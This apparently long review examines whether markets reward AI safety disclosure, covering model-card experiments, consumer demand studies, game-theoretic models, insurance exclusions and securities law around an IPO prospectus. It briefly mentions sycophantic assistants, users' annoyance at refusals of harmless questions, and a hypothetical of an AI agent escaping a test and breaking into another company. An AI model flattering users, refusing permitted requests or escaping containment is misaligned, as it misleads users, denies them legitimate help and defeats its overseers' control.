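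In the batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. If the cards had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about once in a hundred times (p = 0.01). In the batch of 26, however, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect was slightly negative.

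Liang and colleagues call the overall result a moderate increase, which seems generous. The 42 treated models gained about 12% on average if every model counts equally, but about 3% if each batch is weighted by how precisely the team measured it. Both figures are before subtracting the change in the controls.

Thanksgiving doesn't explain why one batch gained so much and the other nothing. The paper suggests that the holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, since people download fewer models then. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and downloads of the control models rose slightly during the same period. With only 16 models in the successful batch, a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the 29% gain.

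Even a solid effect on downloads would not show whether better documentation brings in revenue. Downloading a model from Hugging Face is free, and some downloads come from scripts that repeatedly fetch the same model without anyone reading the card. Three weeks is also too short to show whether new users stayed. Hugging Face promotes model cards and employed the person who wrote these, so it had some interest in a good result. However, the team published the cards and its code for others to check.

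The experiment also cannot show which part of a card attracted users. A detailed card can explain how to install a model and what it is for, as well as where it fails. An outsider who spends 40 minutes on a card is describing a model, not testing it for dangerous capabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about the return on the much more expensive testing behind a frontier developer's system card.

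### What popular models have in common

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study of the same site, examined existing models without changing their cards. It used data on 66,909 models, collected on February 28, 2026. The study compared the most downloaded 10% with the least downloaded 80% on 31 features, such as card length and file format, and repeated the comparison using likes instead of downloads.

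Popular models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 for unpopular ones. Their cards also had more code examples and more links to research papers and to code on GitHub. But the two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65% of the time.

A statistical model that combined 26 of the features did better, ranking the popular AI model above the unpopular one 86% of the time. Card length contributed more than any other feature, but shuffling the lengths among the cards lowered that rate by only 3.5 percentage points.

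There are several ways in which popularity and long cards could go together without the cards attracting anyone:

- A developer whose model already has thousands of users gets more questions and may add the answers to the card.
- A large company has staff to write documentation and a name that attracts downloads whatever the card says. Wu and colleagues recorded what type of organization published each model but didn't control for its reputation.
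- Popularity feeds on itself, because Hugging Face users can sort models by downloads or likes.

Wu and colleagues also measured the cards and the models' popularity at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Their results on quantized models, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware, show why a correlation like this can mislead. Quantized models made up 31% of the models with few likes but only 15% of those with many. The researchers suggest that people download the compressed version of a well-known model and don't bother to like it separately, which would help explain the gap even if compression doesn't make a model unpopular. They also say that their advice about cards is not a causal claim.

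For safety reporting, the correlation matters less than the fact that none of the 31 features records whether a card discusses limits or risks. The researchers found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18 popular cards they read, but they didn't read any unpopular cards for comparison.

Liang and colleagues compared the model cards of popular models with all model cards, using data from October 2022. They found a section on limitations in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models and in 17.4% of all cards. The difference may exist because the popular models had more careful developers, or ones with more to lose. Among the top 100 cards, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for instance that the model was not a diagnostic tool or that whoever deployed it was responsible for the risks. Across all cards, the share was under 12%. Some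 developers of popular models probably write about limits to protect themselves from blame, whether or not it wins users.

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read a random sample of 378 Hugging Face cards from July 2022 for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. Cards in the more downloaded half of the sample differed moderately from the rest in sections such as intended use and training data. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, so the sample can't show whether users reward a discussion of ethics.

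### A laboratory market for AI systems

An experiment can establish cause, which a survey of Hugging Face cannot. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons, with AI systems in place of used cars. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

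Depending on the group, 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems in the pool were bad. The researchers didn't tell participants how many. Good systems had high measured accuracy and had learned from good data. Bad systems had learned from poor data, but one in three still had a high accuracy score. The researchers then varied what participants could see:

- With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names.
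- With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score.
- With full disclosure, they saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data, which together identified every good system.

Each combination of pool and disclosure had 50 people, except full disclosure, which the researchers tested only in the 90% pool, with 30 people. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

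Partial disclosure is like a developer's table of benchmark scores. A low score always means the system is bad, but a high score can come from a good system or from a bad one that happens to do well on the test. Full disclosure adds the information buyers need to tell the two apart.

The pool with 60% bad systems most clearly shows what the label should do. The researchers assumed that people answering for themselves would be right 55% of the time, which earns an average of 16.5 coins per decision. Good systems are right 90% of the time and earn 27 coins, while bad ones are right 15% of the time and earn 4.5.

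Without disclosure, a participant who picks a system at random has a 40% chance of a good one:

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins

That is 3 coins less than the participant would earn alone. With accuracy scores, the participant can rule out the four bad systems that score low. Six systems remain, of which four are good:

4/6 × 27 + 2/6 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins

With the label, using an AI system earns 3 coins more than answering alone. A person who cares only about expected payoff should therefore hand over every decision when the system has the label and none when it doesn't.

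The paper is inconsistent about how accurate the bad systems are. One passage describes them as *wrong* 15% of the time, which would make them better than almost any participant, but the payoffs only make sense if they are *right* 15% of the time. That is much worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so the penalty for a poor choice was probably larger than in most real markets.

The table applies the same assumptions to all three pools. (The paper's own figures for the 30% and 90% pools differ by up to 1.5 coins, but they all have the same sign.)

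| Bad systems in pool | Expected gain, no disclosure | Expected gain, accuracy score | Expected gain, full disclosure | Share delegated, first two conditions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +3.8 | +7.7 | not tested | 60% |
| 60% | −3.0 | +3.0 | not tested | 48% |
| 90% | −9.8 | −6.4 | +10.5 | 33% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to use AI more as disclosure increased, but accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated in any pool, including the 60% pool, where the scores should have changed everyone's decision. People delegated less in worse pools, as the researchers expected, but adjusted much less than the payoffs warranted. They used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when most were. They improved only slightly over 30 decisions, even though they learned after each one whether the answer was correct.

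The results gave more support to the prediction that people would use the available information to make better choices. With accuracy scores, participants chose bad systems less often in every pool. They earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions in the 30% pool and 24 more in the 60% pool, or roughly one extra correct answer in each case. In the 90% pool, the gain was 8 coins, which was not statistically significant.

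Full disclosure raised total use compared with no disclosure. But even when participants could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and lost an average of 147 coins out of the 810 they could have expected. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgment, like to stay in control, or distrust AI for reasons the labels don't address. The experiment didn't test these explanations, although participants more familiar with a task delegated less.

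In the 60% pool, the published estimates imply that accuracy scores cut the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems from about 60% to somewhere near 38%. Each of the four good systems saw its share rise from about 10% to about 15%, while the total number of delegated decisions stayed roughly the same. A developer with a good model may therefore gain from disclosure at its competitors' expense, even if disclosure brings no new customers to AI.

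But participants could not distinguish the good systems from the two bad ones with high scores, so those two should have gained just as much. A rule that required only benchmark scores would reward developers for high scores, whether or not their models worked well in practice. Developers of good systems would still want buyers to have the information that sets their systems apart. In the 90% pool, when full disclosure gave participants that information, the only good system's share of all decisions rose from about 3% to more than half.

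It is uncertain how far this carries over to real sellers. With 50 people in each group, the finding that accuracy scores didn't increase total use is imprecise. In the 60% pool, the data are compatible with anything from halving the odds of delegating to raising them by three quarters. The price was fixed, so the experiment can show a gain in customers but not in revenue. The researchers also supplied the labels, which were free and always truthful, so participants never had to interpret a seller's silence, unlike the players in Jin and colleagues' game.

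Most importantly for safety reporting, a bad system in this market was one that gave wrong answers to its user, who bore the whole loss and learned of it at once (*s* = 1 in the earlier disclosure model). Erlei and colleagues note that safety is harder to measure and communicate than accuracy, and that users might underestimate safety risks even under full disclosure. Neither their experiment nor the Hugging Face studies measure demand for safety separately from demand for usefulness.

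### What consumers would pay for a safer model

There seems to be no published estimate of what consumers would pay for a safer AI model. The closest studies estimate what they would pay for privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company might read users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

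Choices like these show indirectly how much users would pay. If removing a feature makes a plan more attractive by the same amount as a $5 discount, users value the removal at $5. Zou found that users would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and that they valued privacy more when the task was sensitive. The true amount may well be lower, because users didn't actually pay and the calculation left out the choices in which they rejected both plans.

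These features are distinct from safety, and the one customers value most may conflict with it. A developer that wants to catch people misusing its model may need staff to read suspicious conversations. If it describes this monitoring openly, some customers will learn that it does what they would pay most to avoid.

Zou, who works at the company Profound, also asked users which assistants they trusted. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Trust evidently doesn't determine market share on its own, but it may help bring in revenue, since 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Gemini's.

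This trust also probably doesn't come from documentation. Among people who had used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but hadn't used it. Both groups have equal access to Anthropic's system cards. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience, but some of the gap probably exists because people who already trust an assistant are more likely to try it.

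In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people also bid for a label that guaranteed no data leak would occur. The average bid was close to the best one in purely financial terms, and people who used AI personalization tended to bid too much. This is better evidence of demand than a survey answer, and it suggests that consumers will sometimes pay for security they can't check. But the label removed all doubt, and the researchers acknowledge that many real labels can't do that. No developer can promise that its model will never cause harm. A leak would also have cost the bidders money, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on others.

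Users' stated concerns are a poor guide to demand. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, but users' behavior often conflicted with their concerns.

A similar gap may exist between what people say about safety and which answers they prefer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared how highly people rated safety in general with the responses they rewarded. People who rated safety higher appeared somewhat more favorable to refusals, but the link narrowly missed statistical significance even before the researchers corrected for the number of relationships they tested. The link with cautious language was weaker. People who rate safety highly may still be sincere, since someone can want a model that won't help a terrorist and also be annoyed when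 it refuses a harmless question.

How a model declines a request also matters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users preferred partial compliance, in which the model gives some of the requested help but omits the dangerous part, and that current models undervalue such responses. A developer may therefore be able to make strict safeguards less irritating without loosening them. If so, customers would reward the improved refusals, which they see every day, more readily than the underlying safety.

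*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a rough idea of how traits such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, compare with capability in attracting users. In an experiment, participants chose a more sycophantic version of an assistant for a future task 1.5 percentage points less often than the standard one, a marginally significant difference. They chose a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, 5.6 points more often than the older GPT-4o. A developer would apparently lose nothing by avoiding extra flattery but would win more users by releasing a better model.

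A study that directly measures demand for safety would not be hard to design. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models, then picked one model at random. Anyone who bid at least the researchers' cost got access at that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. Because the bid determines whether people buy but not what they pay, they do best by stating their true limit.

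Researchers could use the same method to sell two versions of a model that perform equally well, only one of which has passed an independent safety test. The difference between the bids would show how much the test result is worth to users. The researchers would need to test dangers to the user and dangers to other people separately.

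## What business customers, governments and insurers pay for

Business customers take on some of a model's risks, which may help explain why developers that sell mainly to them disclose more. But a developer profits from a safer model only if it can charge customers for some of what they save.

### Who gains from a safer model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a game-theoretic model to work out how much comes back. The example is a group of competing travel agencies that buy access to the same language model for a customer-service chatbot. They and the developer act in this order:

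1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travelers.

If an agency's chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The model's developer loses nothing directly, and gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble.

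An agency's cost per booking is:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only its original safety training (*N* = 1). *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. The data come from two sources:

*N* = *k* + *n*^ρ

The agency collects *k* itself, and the developer supplies *n*, in which the model's original training counts as 1. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data help a travel agency less than the agency's own data do.

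Suppose *a* is $20, *b* is $1 and β is 1. A booking then costs $21 with the original training, $20.10 when *N* is 10 and $20.05 when *N* is 20. The first nine additional batches of data save 90 cents per booking, and the next ten save only 5 cents.

Now suppose ten agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each takes 325,000 bookings a year, and a batch of data costs $1,000. By Tsoy's formulas, an agency that cuts its cost per booking by $1 gains $400,000. Its nine rivals lose about $33,000 each, because the agency sells more and pushes down the prices they can charge, so the industry gains only $100,000. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses and keeps adding data until another batch would bring in less than $1,000, which happens at *N* = 20. Together they would earn the most if they all stopped at *N* = 10.

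This is Tsoy's result that competition generally leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The extra investment isn't necessarily wasteful, because travelers also gain when bookings become cheaper. Counting their gain raises the best level in the example to about 19.4, close to what the agencies choose. That figure leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to travelers. Tsoy shows that including this harm can raise or lower the best level, because selling less also reduces accidents.

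The developer will pay for fewer batches than would be best for the developer and the agencies together. Let ρ be 0.5, so that 25 batches from the developer do as much for each agency as 5 of its own. If the developer also pays $1,000 a batch, charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as the agencies, it will stop at 6.25 batches. These are worth 2.5 batches to each agency, which then adds 17.5 of its own. Going up to 25 would cost the developer another $18,750 and save each agency $2,500, or $25,000 in all. But the developer would recover only half of that saving through higher fees, so it would lose money even though the developer and the agencies together would be $6,250 better off.

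Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The agencies would pay the developer for the additional work if they could act together, but each bargains alone. The developer also invests less if it charges per token (a small piece of text) instead of by subscription. In the example, its investment falls from 6.25 batches to about 4.1.

The chatbot ends up equally safe in all these cases because the agencies do whatever safety work the developer leaves out, so the developer's underinvestment only wastes money. Underinvestment would be more serious if the customers lacked the data or skill to do the work themselves, as small companies often do. Tsoy finds that with enough customers, the developer may do all the safety work, since each batch helps every customer.

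If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fee and investment in safety stays the same. Adding new liability increases investment if safety work can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

Tsoy's results are theoretical. They cover ordinary errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow, but not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the customers are alike and that AI gives none of them a large enough advantage to drive out the rest.

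For disclosure, the most important assumption is that the agencies know how much safety work the developer has done when they bargain over the fee. Tsoy doesn't analyze what happens if they can't tell, but the example suggests that the developer would do no safety work beyond the original training, because the fee could no longer depend on it. Each agency would then need 19 batches of its own data. Together, the agencies would spend $15,000 more, while the developer would save $5,250.

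Credible disclosure would therefore be worth $9,750 to the group, but the developer would receive only $2,250 of it. If proving its safety work cost $5,000, the developer would not disclose, even though the group would gain from disclosure. This inference from the model adds a reason for silence to those in the unraveling argument, because even when buyers fully value safety, the seller may have to share the gain from proving it.

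### Putting safety duties on one company or both

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard can make products less safe. They consider a developer that brings a model to some level of safety and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist can also make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with safety, and each one's costs grow with the square of the improvement it makes.

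In the simplest numerical case, an unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the two companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of about 0.19. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. If the developer now contributes nothing, the specialist must do all the work or give up the product. It does the work because it still earns a profit of 0.005. Safety falls to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

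If the regulator instead sets requirements for both companies, with a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and each company earns 0.25, more than before. Each benefits from the other's safety work but can't rely on a promise to do it, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation. But the higher profits depend on their assumption that a safer product brings in more revenue. If greater safety mainly benefits people who pay neither company, the same rule would cost both money.

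Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its lack of competition between the companies that use the AI. Neither paper tests its model against data from real companies, so it is uncertain which is the better guide. The risk that Laufer and colleagues describe could also apply to documentation. If only the companies that adapt a model have to document its safety, the developer can leave the work to them, even when they lack the information to do it.

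### What government buyers learn from vendors

American local governments buy most of their AI from vendors, many of which build on another company's model. In 2023, state and local governments founded the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. It asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight.

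For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analyzed 39 completed factsheets. Only one of the nine vendor interviewees worked at a company with more than 50 people. Two researchers scored the factsheets on the Center for Democracy & Technology's three-point scale.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets earned the top score on this. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data. More than half gave no performance results, and none earned the top score for performance metrics. A typical claim was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products. Some answered the question about performance with marketing figures, such as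 a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time.

The factsheets were therefore of little use for judging quality or risk. They helped agencies start a conversation, because officials could see from a vague answer what to ask next. Kuehnert and colleagues think the coalition should use them mainly for this and should not base a quality certification on them alone. Better answers might not have helped every buyer, since both vendors and officials said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical detail. One official didn't want that detail and asked only "how does it solve the problem?"

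Some vendors gave vague answers because they feared that rivals would obtain them through public records requests, and one described its methods as "our edge". Vendors that built on a model such as GPT-4 often couldn't answer questions about training data because the developer hadn't told them. When a frontier developer withholds such information, it is also missing from the documentation of products built on its model, and a city can't get it from the vendor it is paying.

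The researchers asked vendors whether badges, a preferred place in the coalition's marketplace or faster contracts would make disclosure more worthwhile, but the paper doesn't report their answers. According to the paper, vendors completed the factsheets to gain exposure, especially if they were small, and to distinguish themselves from competitors. Several also expected openness to bring opportunities later. One said that in state and local government, "the more you share", the better the opportunities.

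That is one vendor's impression, and the study didn't track which vendors won contracts. There is some reason to doubt it, because although in practice a vendor has to submit a factsheet to join the coalition or sell to member agencies, the coalition mainly checks whether the factsheet is complete. A vendor that fills in all 23 answers with generalities gets the same access as one that publishes a disappointing test result. The interviewees also came from organizations already involved in the coalition, so vendors elsewhere may see even less benefit in disclosure. The coalition keeps a registry of factsheets, so researchers could compare their quality with later contract awards, which would be a much better test than asking vendors what they expect.

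Agencies often rely on certificates instead. Kuehnert and colleagues mention SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Buyers who can't judge the technical details can use these to check quickly that a vendor meets basic standards. Unlike the factsheet, they also reward the vendor directly for passing an outside check. But they cover how an organization runs its operations, and the researchers point out that no comparable certificates exist for bias or for how a model behaves. Even ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, concerns the organization's procedures, and a company can follow those and still sell a model that makes more mistakes than a competitor's.

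Unlike cities, private companies can ask a developer for test results under a confidentiality agreement without exposing the answers to public records requests. Published documents may therefore show less than large customers learn before they buy. If so, business demand could encourage developers to be candid with customers without encouraging them to be candid with the public.

Customers may also ask for protection instead of information. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers offer unlimited indemnities to maintain sales, promising to cover certain losses or legal claims of any size. An indemnity works like the warranties Grossman analyzed, and it gives the developer a reason to prevent the losses it covers. But a customer with a generous indemnity from a wealthy developer has less need to read a system card.

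### From safety evidence to a lower premium

An insurer could reward safety more precisely than most customers can, because it sets a price on risk. Suppose a company wants cover for an AI customer-service agent, and the insurer expects a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim, for an expected cost of $20,000. If the insurer adds 50% for expenses, profit and uncertainty, the premium is $30,000. If test results convince the insurer that using another model would halve the chance of a claim, the premium falls to $15,000. The company should be willing to pay the safer model's developer up to $15,000 a year more.

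Evidence about a model's risk can lower insurance premiums even if it doesn't show that the model is better than average. An insurer that knows only that the chance of a claim is between 1% and 5% will probably charge as if it were close to 5%. If the developer can show that the chance is 3%, its customers may pay less. Insurance could therefore reward developers for disclosing mediocre results, which they would have little reason to advertise.

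For an insurer to use safety test results, the tests have to cover the version of the model and the safeguards that the insured business uses, and the insurer has to be able to check the results. Above all, the results have to predict claims. A model's score on a test of harmful requests, for example, may have little to do with how often it promises customers refunds that the business doesn't offer.

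Another obstacle is that the company paying the premium usually doesn't control the model. Tomei and colleagues point to commercial real estate, where higher premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. A building's owner pays for both the roof and the insurance, so the incentive is direct. A business that uses an AI model can add human review or limit what the model may do, but it can't retrain a frontier model. Its premium influences the developer only if the business is willing to switch models or can bargain by threatening to.

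### What insurers are doing now

Until recently, many companies had some insurance against AI mistakes without asking for it, because their ordinary policies didn't mention AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how this "silent AI" cover is starting to disappear as insurers add exclusions, set lower limits for AI claims and ask applicants new questions.

Much of the change concerns general liability insurance, which covers claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, the office introduced forms that let an insurer exclude claims involving generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation. According to AI Central's newsletter article *The coverage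 gap*, a narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury, so physical harm stays insured.

Insurers don't have to use these forms. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (Jones Day, 2026), a law firm's note from April, says that traditional policies still cover many AI losses. The trade press has since reported that exclusions are spreading. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gave a rough idea of the scale, though "thousands" may still be a small part of such a large market. By November, exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could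 lead to disputes over claims.

AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely includes it. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

An exclusion of this kind gives a developer no reward through the premium for a safer model or a better system card, because customers lose their cover however safe their model is. Exclusions could still increase demand for safety, because they leave customers to bear their own losses. In the travel-agency example, each agency would aim for an *N* of 20 without insurance, but only about 9 if insurance paid 80% of the cost of accidents and the premium didn't depend on safety.

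Customers will respond this way only if they know they have lost their cover, because a company that wrongly believes it is insured has no new reason to ask a developer for evidence of safety. Lucas reports that most haven't checked. In October, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies, brokers warn clients to check* (Recamara, 2026) likewise reported that brokers were urging businesses to look at their policies.

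Separate AI insurance policies are more likely to encourage disclosure. Jones Day says that insurers are trying to sell them alongside the new exclusions. A separate policy needs its own price, so the insurer has to find out which models and uses are riskier. Insurers have also begun to ask applicants questions about AI, which could serve the same purpose. Applicants could answer some of these questions with a developer's documentation if it describes the product they use.

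### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues build on developments like these to argue that markets can provide much of AI governance. They expect a developer that reduces the risk of its models to attract investors, get insurance on good terms and win contracts more easily, which will lead competitors to follow. Their argument covers insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks on companies, all of which need standardized disclosure. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

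They describe the value of an AI project to a cautious company with a simple formula:

value = *E* − λσ

*E* is the expected return, σ (the standard deviation) measures how uncertain the return is, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $10 million and a σ of $4 million. To a company with a λ of 0.5, it is worth $8 million. If better information about the model reduces σ to $2 million, the project is worth $9 million, and the developer may be able to charge more.

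But information can also lower what a customer will pay. Tomei and colleagues allow for this by making λ depend on how much the company doesn't know. In one illustration, missing information makes companies too cautious. With the numbers above, that would raise λ to about 0.82 and lower the project's value to $6.7 million, so full disclosure would add $1.3 million. In the other, companies that know little are overconfident. λ is then about 0.30 and the project seems to be worth $8.8 million, so full disclosure would lower its value by $0.8 million. They say that risk aversion is low when there is a lot of hype about AI. If they are right, disclosure may lose a developer sales during a boom, when companies are adopting AI fastest.

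Procurement offers the best precedents for the optimistic view, because a large buyer can insist on evidence. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, makes its contractors meet detailed safety, performance and reporting requirements. Walmart and Apple similarly influence how their suppliers treat workers and the environment. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements are expensive to meet and can shut out smaller competitors. How well these precedents carry over to AI is also uncertain. An engineer can test a rocket part against a specification, but the factsheets show that many public buyers of AI don't yet know what to specify or how to read the answers.

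The insurance part of the argument relies largely on cybersecurity, where insurers have charged less to companies with good defenses and refused cover to some with bad ones. Tomei and colleagues believe this has encouraged companies to protect themselves better. They also list several obstacles in AI. Insurers can't easily see how a model works, courts haven't settled who is liable for what, and many industries depend on the same few models.

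Insurers also have few past losses for estimating future ones. If 3,000 customers use a model for a year without a serious claim, an insurer can be 95% confident only that a customer's yearly risk is below about 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 customers, and the developer may well have replaced the model by the end of the year. This shortage of data should make test results more valuable to insurers, but it also means that nobody can yet show which results are associated with fewer claims.

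Insurers face a different problem when many of their customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year on average and hardly ever more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw causes all the claims, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. It has to charge its customers for keeping that $1 billion available.

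Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he was worried about a failure that hit many companies at once, according to AI Central. That concern may weaken the link between a frontier developer's safety and its premiums. An insurer might charge more to cover the most popular model than to cover a slightly riskier one that few of its other customers use.

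The greatest harms are too large to insure. Suppose that a developer buys $500 million of cover and that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000 because the policy limits its losses. Safeguards that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public but would reduce expected claims by only about $250,000. The premium would therefore give the developer little incentive to install them, let alone to publish evidence that they work.

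Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could raise the limit. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. For hurricanes, the trigger can be a measured wind speed. A trigger for AI is harder to define. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty software update, as a case where triggers didn't match actual losses. Investors would also have to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, with even less experience than insurers have with ordinary mistakes.

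## What investors and securities law draw out

When a disaster is too large to insure, a company's shareholders bear part of the loss, and American law requires the company to warn them before they buy. Anthropic did so on October 26, 2026, when it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Companies don't usually volunteer such warnings, but they include them in a share offering because omitting a danger can cost them far more than disclosing it.

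### The value of a long list

The prospectus is part of the registration statement, Form S-1, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Its risk factors section must describe what could harm the investment. If the registration statement is wrong about a material fact, or omits one it should have included, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the offered shares sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares, though these defendants can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

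A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and the size of its effect. A 1% chance of wiping out a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If it had hidden a serious danger and the price fell to $60 when the danger became public, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Adding a paragraph of warning takes lawyers a few hours, and buyers rarely have grounds to sue a company for overstating its dangers.

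A long list of risk factors is weak evidence of how dangerous a company is. Careful and careless developers both gain from warning about runaway AI, so investors can't use the warning to tell them apart. The SEC has tried to discourage padding by telling companies to avoid generic risks or put them at the end and, since 2020, by requiring a short summary when the risk factor section exceeds 15 pages.

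Forecasts carry more legal risk in an initial public offering (IPO) than they do later. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives established public companies some protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections, if they add meaningful warnings, but it excludes IPOs. Courts may still find that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone, which gives a company going public another reason to write them.

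Warning investors that something could happen doesn't protect a company if it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, which had warned that privacy failures could occur when it allegedly already knew of one on its social network Google+. This is probably the most useful part of securities law for AI developers, because it gives them a reason to report actual incidents.

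Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a public company must also report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. But the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a developer's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company, the developer might not have to report it under this rule, even if the public found it alarming.

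Securities law also sometimes keeps companies quiet. The L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment on its prospectus, citing the rules that limit what it may say during an offering.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

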